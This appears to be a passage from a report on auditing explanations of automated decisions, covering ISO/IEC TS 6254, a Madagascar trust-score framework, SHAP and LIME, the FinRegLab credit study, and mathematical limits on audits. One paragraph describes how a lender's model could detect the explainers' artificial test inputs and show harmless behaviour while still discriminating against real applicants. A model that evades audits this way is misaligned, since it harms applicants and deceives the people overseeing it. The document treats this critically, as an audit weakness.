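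| Criterion audit | External auditor | Whatever the criteria require | None in the New York example, which concerns bias | Criteria fixed in advance |

### The international specification

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a document devoted to explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is a Technical Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It defines explanation more carefully than these procedures do, but it offers guidance on choosing explanation methods rather than an audit procedure. The US standards body INCITS adopted it without changes (INCITS, 2026).

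Under TS 6254, an explanation can give either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it had any effect. Suppose the retailer's policy is to reject anyone with less than three years of management experience. "Too little management experience" would then be an adequate justification for rejecting the applicant with two years, even though her career break was what lowered her score. The Court of Justice required an account of the procedure actually applied, so a company could meet TS 6254's definition of an explanation by giving a justification and still fall short of what the court required for CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract.

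The specification also allows explanations for end users to put comprehension ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings". It is reasonable to leave out detail and to emphasise things the person can change. But a company could also use this allowance to help justify giving a reason that is easy to understand and wrong.

TS 6254 defines "behavioural accuracy", which comes closer to something an auditor could test. It is how well the outcomes an explanation predicts match the system's actual decisions. If the rule "less than three years of experience means rejection" correctly predicts 95 of 100 decisions, it has high behavioural accuracy. The rule could still misdescribe the model, which might be rejecting people for career breaks if those people also tend to have less experience. In a draft from March 2025, ISO/IEC listed confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion among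 the concerns about explanations.

### A trust score from Madagascar

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) replace much of the auditor's judgment with a calculation in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*. They had earlier used SHAP and LIME to explain food-security predictions for Madagascar's 23 regions, and often got different explanations for nearly identical inputs. Their framework scores an explanation tool separately for robustness and fidelity, then combines the two scores.

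To measure robustness, the auditor takes one case, adds a little random noise to its inputs, and runs the explanation tool again. The auditor converts each set of importance scores into shares that add up to 1, then compares the shares using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the shares are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when the two explanations have no features in common. To measure fidelity, the auditor replaces the features that the tool ranks highest with their average values and sees how far the model's output moves. The formulas are:

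- Robustness = 1 − the average divergence between the original explanation and the explanations of the noisy copies
- Fidelity = 1 − |original output − output after masking| ÷ |original output|
- Trust Score = α × robustness + β × fidelity, where α + β = 1

Ralinirina and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each case and averaged the fidelity scores from masking the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features. They set the weights α and β to 0.5 each, but suggest weighting fidelity more heavily for regulatory uses. They don't propose a threshold above which an explanation counts as trustworthy.

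They tried the framework on 253 records with 83 features each, covering climate, farming, prices and health. The models predicted one of four levels of chronic malnutrition, and only three records belonged to the mildest level. One model was a neural network. The other two, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. All three scored above 0.99 for separating the levels on test data, where 1 is perfect.

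The explanations were much less impressive. SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero for some XGBoost predictions. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that an accurate model can have uninformative explanations, and that auditors should check for overfitting (a model memorising its training data) before relying on the scores. When they retrained the models with settings meant to reduce overfitting, the Trust Score rose for all six combinations of model and tool.

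### A fidelity formula that runs backwards

The fidelity formula gives lower scores when masking the top features shifts the prediction more, which is the opposite of what Ralinirina and colleagues intend. They write that a value near 1 means that masking these features noticeably shifts the prediction. But if a model's output falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the auditor masks the features that the explanation named, fidelity is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25. If the output stays at 0.8, fidelity is 1, even though masking the features made no difference.

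The published results fit the formula as printed. Fidelity mostly falls as the auditor masks more features, as it should if a high value means little change. The Trust Score therefore gives higher scores to tools that pick out features that matter less. Reversing the fidelity part, so that a larger shift raises a tool's score, changes the ranking considerably. The mean fidelities and the last column here are recalculated from the published figures for the three original models.

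| Model and tool | Robustness | Mean fidelity | Published Trust Score | Score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
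| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |

LIME on the neural network drops from second place to last. Masking LIME's top three features changed the network's output by less than 2% on average, while masking SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. Ralinirina and colleagues took the LIME result as evidence that LIME's top three features were important to the network.

The XGBoost results are harder to interpret because the model's output changed by about 38% whether the auditor masked three features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues think the model was so confident that the measure stopped working. But the top three features might instead have accounted for nearly all of the effect, in which case both tools had found the right ones. Masking three randomly chosen features would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't include that comparison.

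Another problem is that the robustness score can be high even when the explanations have no content. When SHAP returned only zeros, Ralinirina and colleagues added the same tiny number to every feature so that they could calculate the divergence. This gives all 83 features an equal share. If the noisy copies also produce only zeros, the explanations match exactly and robustness is 1. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest robustness of any combination, and these empty explanations may account for part of that.

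The score can also stay high when the explanation changes in a way that matters to the person affected. Suppose three features have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a little noise makes the top two swap places. Robustness is still about 0.93, although the main reason for the decision has changed.

A second auditor would have to guess several settings. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is large for a literacy rate between 0 and 1 but negligible for rainfall in millimetres, and Ralinirina and colleagues do not mention rescaling when they describe the data preparation. They also do not specify how to turn negative importance scores into shares, or which of a model's four class outputs to use in the fidelity formula. They do acknowledge that random noise is a poor stand-in for a real event such as a drought, and that choosing the weights requires expert judgment.

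### What paperwork can and cannot do

The main objection to checklists is that they can make an audit repeatable by checking whether an explanation exists instead of whether it is accurate, which is harder to judge. Two auditors at the retailer would both correctly mark the SHAP report as available, even though the rejected applicant had been given a misleading reason.

*Proposal for Algo-scores* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) would give AI systems a letter grade like the energy label on a fridge. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that AI has no agreed unit equivalent to the watt, so she bases the grade on whether the company has completed certain tasks and documents. A company could therefore earn a better grade by adding a model card, without improving a single explanation. It could also earn a plus if an independent auditor had verified its information, but this helps only if the auditor checks more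 than whether the documents exist.

Raji and colleagues also warn about box-ticking. They recommend asking engineers to describe what they did instead of asking yes/no questions. An engineer who has to describe how the team checked its rejection reasons will find it harder to hide that nobody checked. This probably makes the audit more thorough but somewhat less reproducible, because open answers need interpretation.

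Defenders of documentation can reply that no technical test is possible without records. Medical device manufacturers must document each stage of development in a design history file. Raji and colleagues propose a similar file for algorithms, which would let a later auditor reconstruct the important decisions. They also cite surveys of tax auditing which suggest that companies are more willing to accept results from a fixed and vetted procedure.

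Several items in Galdon Clavell's checklist serve the same purpose: a digital signature on the code, a version history with each version's training parameters, log files, and a policy for keeping a sample of the training data for audits. With these records and the original application, an auditor could reload the model that scored the rejected applicant a year earlier and repeat the test with her experience and her career break.

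This reply is partly convincing, but it depends on the records including the reason the company gave each person. The checklist covers the tracing of inputs and outputs but doesn't specifically require a company to keep those reasons. A regulator could easily add that requirement.

Documentation can let readers find and correct errors in an audit method, as the Madagascar framework shows. Ralinirina and colleagues published their formulas and their results at every level of masking, so a reader can discover that the fidelity score is inverted and recalculate the ranking. A reader given only a certificate with LIME's score of 0.812 on the neural network could not have found the error.

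## Explanation tools tested on consumer credit models

SHAP and LIME, which often gave conflicting explanations in Madagascar, are also common in consumer lending. Refused applicants in the US are entitled to the few principal reasons for the decision, so a lender whose model uses hundreds of facts needs a way to pick them out. In 2023 FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University published a test of whether these tools pick the right reasons.

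### How SHAP works

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a prediction among the features that produced it. It uses a rule the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 10% with nothing known about an applicant, 16% with her income known, 20% with her debt known, and 30% with both known. Income adds 6 points if it comes first (from 10% to 16%) but 10 points if it comes after debt (from 20% to 30%). SHAP gives income the average, 8 points. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after income, so it gets 12. The two values add up to the full 20-point rise from 10% to 30%.

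With more features, the Shapley value averages over every order in which they could arrive. For feature i out of n features, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in the set and v(S) is the prediction with only those features known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. With two features, each share is one half, which gives the averages above.

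Most models cannot make a prediction when some inputs are missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with other people's values, known as background data. To estimate an applicant's risk from income alone, it keeps the applicant's income, substitutes the debts of perhaps 100 other people one at a time, and averages the 100 predictions.

The choice of those people can change the main reason. Suppose the 10% starting point was the average for all applicants, and the lender switches to a background of approved applicants. The predictions might be 5% with nothing known, 13% with only income known, 10% with only debt known and still 30% with both. Income gets 14 points and debt 11, so income replaces debt as the top reason, although the model and the applicant are the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that different backgrounds define different Shapley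 values, so the difference between the two answers is not an estimation error. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons with a variant of Shapley values and concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open.

Calculating SHAP values exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. In a model with 44 features, there are about 8.8 trillion sets of other features to consider for each feature. A version called KernelSHAP therefore tries a random sample of sets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

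### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one applicant with a simple formula. It works in four steps:

1. Make several thousand artificial variations on the applicant by randomly changing her features.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, using those weights.

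The fitting step finds the formula g that minimises Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where z is a variation, w(z) is its weight, and f(z) is the model's prediction for it. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's result depends on which values count as close to the applicant's. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to anyone with debts below €20,000 and 30% to everyone else, and the applicant owes €25,000. If LIME samples debts of €23,000, €25,000 and €27,000, the risk is always 30%, and the coefficient for debt is zero. If it samples €15,000, €25,000 and €35,000 with equal weights, the coefficient is one percentage point per €1,000. Each coefficient comes from the best linear fit to its samples, but only the second would lead the lender to name debt as a reason.

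SHAP and LIME also measure different things. A SHAP value is a feature's contribution compared with the background data, while a LIME coefficient is a slope. Suppose every €1,000 of debt adds one point of risk, and an applicant owes the average amount. SHAP gives her debt a contribution of zero because it equals the average, while LIME finds the slope of one point per €1,000. Both results are correct, although only LIME's shows that debt affects risk.

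### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested tools from seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source versions of SHAP and LIME themselves. They gave every company the same credit models to explain, so differences in the explanations could not come from differences in the models.

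The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers used the records of just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether each applicant would run into serious trouble with card debt, or go bankrupt, within 24 months of opening an account.

The researchers built two simple models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, each using 44 features. Their two complex models, a larger neural network and the tree-based XGBoost, each used 652 features. The complex models predicted better. In random pairs of one applicant who later defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 82% for logistic regression.

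Each company received data on the same 3,000 applicants, whose default risk XGBoost had put above 10%, the study's cut-off for approval. For each applicant, the company had to name the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Five companies completed the task, and the researchers added four open-source tools to the comparison.

### The two fidelity tests

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and colleagues devised two indirect tests of fidelity.

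The nearest-neighbour test looks for another real applicant with almost the same values on the four features the tool named. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to high card balances, a recent missed payment, a short credit history and many recent applications. If the model would approve someone else with the same four problems, something else must have contributed to the refusal. With a good tool, the model should therefore approve few of these neighbours.

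The perturbation test changes the four named features in the applicant's favour and measures how far the predicted risk falls. The researchers compared this fall with the results of changing four random features and of changing the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. The second comparison is stricter because a correlated feature often carries much of the same information.

| Source of the four features | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in predicted risk, logistic regression | Change in predicted risk, complex models |
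|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (four tools) | 9% | 4% | −7 points | −4 points |
| LIME (three tools) | 18% | 28% | −12 points | +1 point |
| Random choice | 27% | 33% | +1 point | 0 points |

On the complex models, the four best tools all ranked features by their positive SHAP values, and the features they named beat random and correlated features every time. LIME did much worse. The features it named beat random ones in 78% of the nearest-neighbour comparisons and only 56% of the perturbation ones, and changing them raised the predicted risk slightly on average.

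The other two SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the risk. This is a basic mistake when explaining a refusal. If a long credit history lowers an applicant's risk by 12 points and high debt raises it by 10, the absolute ranking lists the long credit history as the first reason for refusing her. The complex models classified 15% to 24% of these two tools' neighbours as acceptable, compared with 6% or less for the four best tools.

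In the nearest-neighbour test, the best group of SHAP tools outperformed LIME by 9 percentage points for logistic regression and by 24 for the complex models. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME works better with logistic regression because it relies on a linear approximation. But their complex models also had almost 15 times as many features, so the study cannot separate the effect of model type from that of the number of features.

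The two tests also ranked the tools differently for logistic regression. SHAP had fewer approved neighbours, but changing the features that LIME identified reduced the risk more.

Even the best explanations covered only part of a complex model's behaviour, since the four most important features can still leave most of a decision unexplained. Changing the four features that the best tool named brought only 15% of refused applicants below the cut-off. Many had started far above it, and each feature had little influence because the model used 652.

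### Agreement between the tools

Blattner and colleagues then counted how many features each pair of tools had in common in their lists of four. For the complex models, pairs from the best group of SHAP tools shared an average of 1.79 features, slightly below the two that would give a Jaccard overlap of one third. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of only 0.31.

Some of this disagreement is trivial. One tool might identify the change in all monthly balances and another might identify the change in store card balances, but a lender could reasonably describe both to the applicant as rising debt. The researchers therefore repeated the count with related features grouped together.

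| Grouping | Best SHAP tools, logistic regression | Best SHAP tools, complex models | LIME, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| 56 categories (type of information and loan) | 2.60 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| 14 categories (type of information) | 2.71 | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| 4 categories (type of loan) | 3.17 | 3.10 | 2.41 |

According to the study's introduction, grouping resolves most of the disagreement among good tools on complex models. The results support this only for the broadest grouping, which has four categories, including "mortgage" and "credit card". That grouping removed 59% of the disagreement, while the groupings with 14 and 56 categories removed about 21% and about 15%.

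Agreement within four categories is weak evidence that the tools found the same reasons. Under that grouping, even the LIME tools, which had performed poorly on fidelity, shared 2.41 features out of four. The published figures for this grouping also seem to contain an error. The average across all 36 pairs of tools is 3.51, which is higher than the averages for SHAP pairs and for LIME pairs. If every pair counts equally, the mixed pairs would have to share about 4.3 features out of four, which is impossible.

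A separate analysis better supports the idea that good tools find related features. On the complex models, the average correlation between the features that two of the best SHAP tools identified was 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for LIME.

Switching models changed the explanations more than switching between good tools did. When the same SHAP tools explained XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30% of the named features matched. The mismatch is not necessarily an error, because the two models may have rejected the same applicant based on different features.

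### From a reason to a route to approval

In the usability test, the researchers asked the companies for a set of changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year, which US law does not require. They told the companies which features could change in that time and how much they typically did. They asked for no more than four changes if possible.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved, average tool | Applicants approved, best tool | Changes suggested by the best tool |
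|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 100% | 4 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 98% | 235 |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 73% | 538 |

An applicant cannot do much with a list of 235 changes. The four changes that worked for everyone under logistic regression were not always realistic either, since 52% of them were larger than any change the researchers had seen in a year. Recommendations also differed between tools. For XGBoost, a typical pair of tools had no recommended feature in common for 88% of applicants.

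The features that explained a refusal often differed from those that could reverse it. For about a third of applicants, a company's list of reasons had no feature in common with its suggested route to approval. For example, a bankruptcy may be the true reason for a refusal, but the applicant cannot remove it. A notice that uses one list both to explain a refusal and to show how to reverse it may therefore do one of these badly.

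The test probably makes the explanation tools look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers chose refused applicants at random, including some whose risk was so high that no realistic changes would have helped them. The test also changed one feature at a time, whereas someone who pays off a credit card usually improves several at once.

### What the study could not test

The lack of ground truth is the most important limit. Blattner and colleagues could show that a tool did better than random features or another tool, but not that it had found the true main reasons. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the findings, argues that such comparisons are still a systematic way to evaluate tools. They are reasonable for rejecting bad tools, because a tool that fails to beat random features should not be used for refusal notices,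 whatever the true reasons were.

The study also could not test how lenders turn technical features into reasons that an applicant can read in a notice, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of certain features. The study's models had gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's own.

Readers cannot find out how any particular product performed, because Blattner and colleagues withheld the companies' names from the results and changed the labels between sections. Another auditor could use the written descriptions to repeat the tests on other data, but a lender choosing between the seven companies would learn only which general method to prefer.

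The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the project. JPMorgan Chase is a lender and Mastercard depends on card use, so both have an interest in how regulators treat complex credit models. Not all the results favour the industry, since some tools did no better than chance.

FinRegLab also found that no single tool was best for every regulatory task. Using explanations to find and drop the few features that contributed most to racial disparities made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better.

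### Why explanations still disagree

Later studies have separated several causes of disagreement that an auditor might otherwise confuse. The simplest is randomness in the tool itself. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same neural network and the same refused applicant in a German credit data set. The first run gave the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while the second gave savings, current account status and credit history. The model had refused the applicant with high confidence, and only SHAP's random sampling differed between the runs.

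Fixing the random seed would make the tool return the same list every time, but that list would still be an arbitrary choice among several. Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. Running the tool many times is the obvious remedy, but it can be slow. A single run covering 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Summarising the background data into a few typical people made the results steadier, but they could differ sharply from results based on the full data.

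Retraining a model can also change its SHAP explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. All the models were about equally accurate. SHAP ranked the strongest and weakest features consistently, but the order of those in the middle varied. This is fairly reassuring for a lender that reports only the top few reasons. But Lin and Wang ranked features by their total importance across all accounts, and the reasons given for one person could vary more than that overall ranking.

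SHAP explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP feature rankings for pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In about 35% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the rankings had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one.

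Matching yes-or-no answers is a loose test of whether two models are equivalent, because they can give the same answer when one estimates an applicant's risk at 11% and the other at 60%. But the result is a warning for auditors with only black-box access. An auditor might train a readable copy of a lender's model, confirm that it makes the same decisions, and explain the copy instead, but the copy's reasons could be wrong for the original.

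A routine choice about data can affect an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) took a model that predicts income from US census data and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of broad age bands. Of the 120 people tested, at most 5.8% had a change in predicted class. But 45% to 94%, depending on the bands, kept the same predicted class and had an unusually large change in SHAP's value for age. The ranking of features barely changed, so a lender that reports only the top reasons might not notice. When Patel reran each tool without changing anything, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

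LIME's stability depends partly on the model it explains. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME's stability score on German credit data was 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees. Auditors should therefore not assume that a tool that was stable on one lender's model will be stable on another's.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a short procedure for deciding whether two methods really disagree:

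1. Confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare how they treat missing features and what baseline they use.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a longer, more accurate run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

Many published disagreements would fail the second step because the methods were calculating different quantities. Such disagreements aren't evidence against the methods, but a lender still has to decide which quantity to report to the applicant.

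*XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and found similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and current account status. It treats such agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is useful for deciding where to look first, but it is easy to over-interpret because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values and could share the same error.

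Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could explain models trained on 39,239 consumer loans. When given a ranking of features, the language models almost always kept the right top features. Without the ranking, their own lists matched the reference poorly. Newer language models may do better, but a plausible guess about why people default is not evidence of what a particular credit model did. Geng and colleagues recommend using language models to put an existing ranking into words, which leaves an auditor with a ranking to check.

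### Impossible inputs and the intrusion-detection audit

SHAP and LIME both explain a model by running it on artificial cases, some of which could not exist. If LIME changes each feature separately, it may create an applicant whose average card balance is higher than her maximum balance. The credit model's training data included no such applicant, so its output for her may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

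El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied this problem in models that detect network attacks. Network data follow strict rules. For example, an average can't exceed a maximum, and certain markers appear only in traffic that uses a particular protocol. The researchers changed how LIME creates its variations and repaired any that broke the rules they had specified.

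El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and data set. In six of them, ordinary LIME was perfectly repeatable, with a Jaccard overlap of 1.0 between the top features from repeated runs. With the new sampling, the overlap in those six fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. They changed the sampling and the repairs together, so the comparison does not show which caused the drop.

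The perfect scores showed that LIME was repeatable, but not that another defensible sampling method would reproduce its explanations. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured fidelity by replacing important features with average values. The sign of the result changed in five of the 12 combinations, so a tool that had seemed to identify influential features could appear to do the opposite.

The new version of LIME was not clearly better. Its average fidelity score on neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Ordinary LIME might have looked good only because of impossible cases, or the new sampling might have made its explanations worse. The fidelity test can't show which, because replacing features with averages can itself create unrealistic traffic.

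Impossible cases also give a dishonest company a way to cheat. Patel cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues that SHAP and LIME can produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. A lender's system could detect the artificial applicants and score them by an unbiased rule while still discriminating against real ones. FinRegLab's nearest-neighbour test is harder to fool this way because it checks the stated reasons against how the model treats other real applicants.

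## Mathematical limits on checking explanations

FinRegLab's nearest-neighbour test works only if the auditor can find other applicants similar to the one who was refused. This is usually easy when the auditor has only a few facts about each applicant, but when there are hundreds of facts, there may be no similar applicant. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove how the number of cases an auditor needs depends on how widely each explanation applies.

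### An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations

Suppose a company screens job applications with a secret model. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, collects a random sample of applications, each with the model's yes-or-no decision and the company's explanation. The auditor cannot look inside the model or choose which applications to test. A company that controls both the model and the explanation tool can bias the explanations in its own favour, so the auditor needs a way to check them.

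Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation for a case x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region, meaning a set of possible cases that includes x, and gₓ is a simple rule that should match the model f inside that region. For example, an explanation might state that the model rejects applicants with less than three years' experience and no degree. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "reject". The anchors method produces explanations of this kind. LIME roughly fits the definition too, with a linear formula as the rule.

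Three quantities describe how good and how broad the explanations are:

- The local loss of one explanation is the share of cases in its region that the rule gets wrong: L(x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ].
- The explainability loss is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses: L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ].
- The locality, λ, is the share of the population that falls in the smallest region.

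Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants fit the description above, and the model accepts 10 of them. The region covers 2% of applicants and the local loss is 5%, which is acceptable if γ is 10%. If 300 of the 10,000 applicants received explanations with a local loss of 10% or more, the explainability loss is 3%. Averaging the local losses would be simpler, but a few terrible explanations could produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

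A low loss is easy to achieve with a tiny region. If the region contains only the applicant, the rule "reject" is always right but adds no information beyond the decision. A rule that covered everyone, however, would have to replace the whole model.

### Why small regions need so much data

To check a rule, the auditor needs to see other cases in its region. A sample of n cases contains about λn from a region that covers a share λ of the population. Finding 50 cases in the region therefore takes a sample of about 5,000 if the region covers 1% of the population, and about 50 million if it covers one in a million.

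Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method avoids this problem in general. Let ε₂ be the error the auditor will accept in the estimate of the explainability loss, and ε₁ the leeway around the threshold γ. Let ε be the larger of the two. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

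where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. The theorem requires ε₁ and ε₂ to be below 1/48 and γ to be below 1/3, and makes mild assumptions about the data. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/λ.

The matching upper bound comes from a simple audit. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes the explanations from the first part, and tests each on the cases from the second part that fall in its region. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this needs about

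1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. Halving the size of the smallest region doubles the second term, and halving ε₁ quadruples it.

The lower bound is harder to prove than it looks, because an auditor with too few cases to judge any single explanation might still combine weak evidence from thousands of them. An invented example shows how combining evidence can fail. Suppose γ is 15% and the auditor sees one other case in each explanation's region. At one company, every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region. At another, half the explanations are always right and each of the others is wrong for 20% of its region. The auditor finds a 10% error rate at both companies, but the explainability loss is zero at the first and 50% at the second.

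Seeing two cases per region would help distinguish the companies, because both cases would be errors 1% of the time at the first company and 2% at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore construct pairs of possibilities that match for every number of cases up to a chosen limit. An auditor who sees fewer cases than that limit in every region gets no evidence about which possibility is real.

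### The three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which accurate linear explanations must cover only tiny regions. Each case is a point described by d numbers, and the points lie on three nested spheres that almost touch. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which cuts the ball with a flat surface and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

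If d is at least 5, the explanation for any point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least one sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1 − d) of the data.

| Numbers describing each case (d) | Largest share of the data a more accurate explanation can cover |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion |

With d = 20, even a data set of 8 billion people would have only about seven in such a region.

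The one-sixth bound comes from pairing each point on one sphere with the nearest point on the next. The correct answers for the two points differ, but the points are so close that a flat cut rarely passes between them. In a large enough ball, the rule is right about both points in at most a third of the pairs. It is wrong about at least one point in each of the rest, so it is wrong about at least a third of the paired points. The paired points make up at least half of the region, so the overall error is at least one sixth.

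The published proof has a mistake in the step about region size. It takes 3^(1 − d) as the maximum share of a sphere's surface that a 60-degree cap can cover, but the lemma it cites gives that figure as a minimum. In 20 dimensions such a cap covers about 1% of the surface, not one part in 1.16 billion. The stated result is probably still correct, because the spheres are so close together that a flat cut also fails in much narrower caps, but the proof supports only the weaker limit of about 1%. The mistake does not affect the general bounds on the data an auditor needs.

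The example is also artificial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers have similarly small regions, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly apply to another. This is plausible, but they did not measure the regions of any real tool.

### Audits the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to SHAP, because a list of SHAP values does not include a region or a rule. SHAP is still no easier to audit, since the auditor would first have to decide what the values predict about other cases.

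Auditors may also avoid the problem when tables have few columns. The anchors method is designed to find regions that cover many cases, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check anchors on such data. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports the negative result for anchors in general, using a different mathematical approach that applies directly to rules with a single fixed answer.

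Unlike the auditor in the theorem, one who can choose inputs could invent hundreds of applicants inside the region and submit them to the model, instead of waiting for a suitable one. But the local loss depends on which cases occur in reality, so the auditor would have to avoid impossible ones, such as the applicant whose average card balance exceeds her maximum. White-box access could help further, because the auditor might work out from the parameters how the model behaves throughout a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that audits of complex models need an auditor with more access, but do not specify what kind.

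A company could make an audit easier by publishing the region each explanation applies to and the share of past cases that fall within that region. The auditor would then know in advance how much data the check requires. A low explainability loss would still not be enough reason to trust the company, since an explanation can match the model locally and mislead in some other way.

### One query for a linear model

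Some explanations make an audit much easier. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who uses explanations to test whether a hidden model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change a decision. For example, the auditor might test whether a lender's model is sensitive to postcode, which can stand in for race.

Without explanations, the auditor could submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the decision differs in 1% of all such pairs, the auditor needs to test about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one where it differs. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, it is more efficient to learn its weights through well-chosen queries. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

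One query is enough to check whether a linear model uses a feature, provided the query returns the closest possible application that gets the opposite decision as a counterfactual explanation. Each feature in that application differs from the original in proportion to its weight in the model, so a feature with zero weight does not change.

Suppose a model gives a weight of 3 to income, 4 to savings and 0 to postcode, all measured in standard units. An applicant scores 25 points below the cut-off. The shortest route to the cut-off raises income by 3 units and savings by 4, since 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, and leaves postcode unchanged. The auditor learns that postcode has no effect and that the weights on income and savings are in the ratio 3 to 4. A second auditor who started with a different applicant would find the same ratio, so the result is reproducible.

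Other explanations helped less. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no information beyond the decisions themselves, though in experiments typical anchors considerably reduced the number of queries. For a decision tree that reveals the path behind each decision, the worst-case number of queries grows with the size of the tree.

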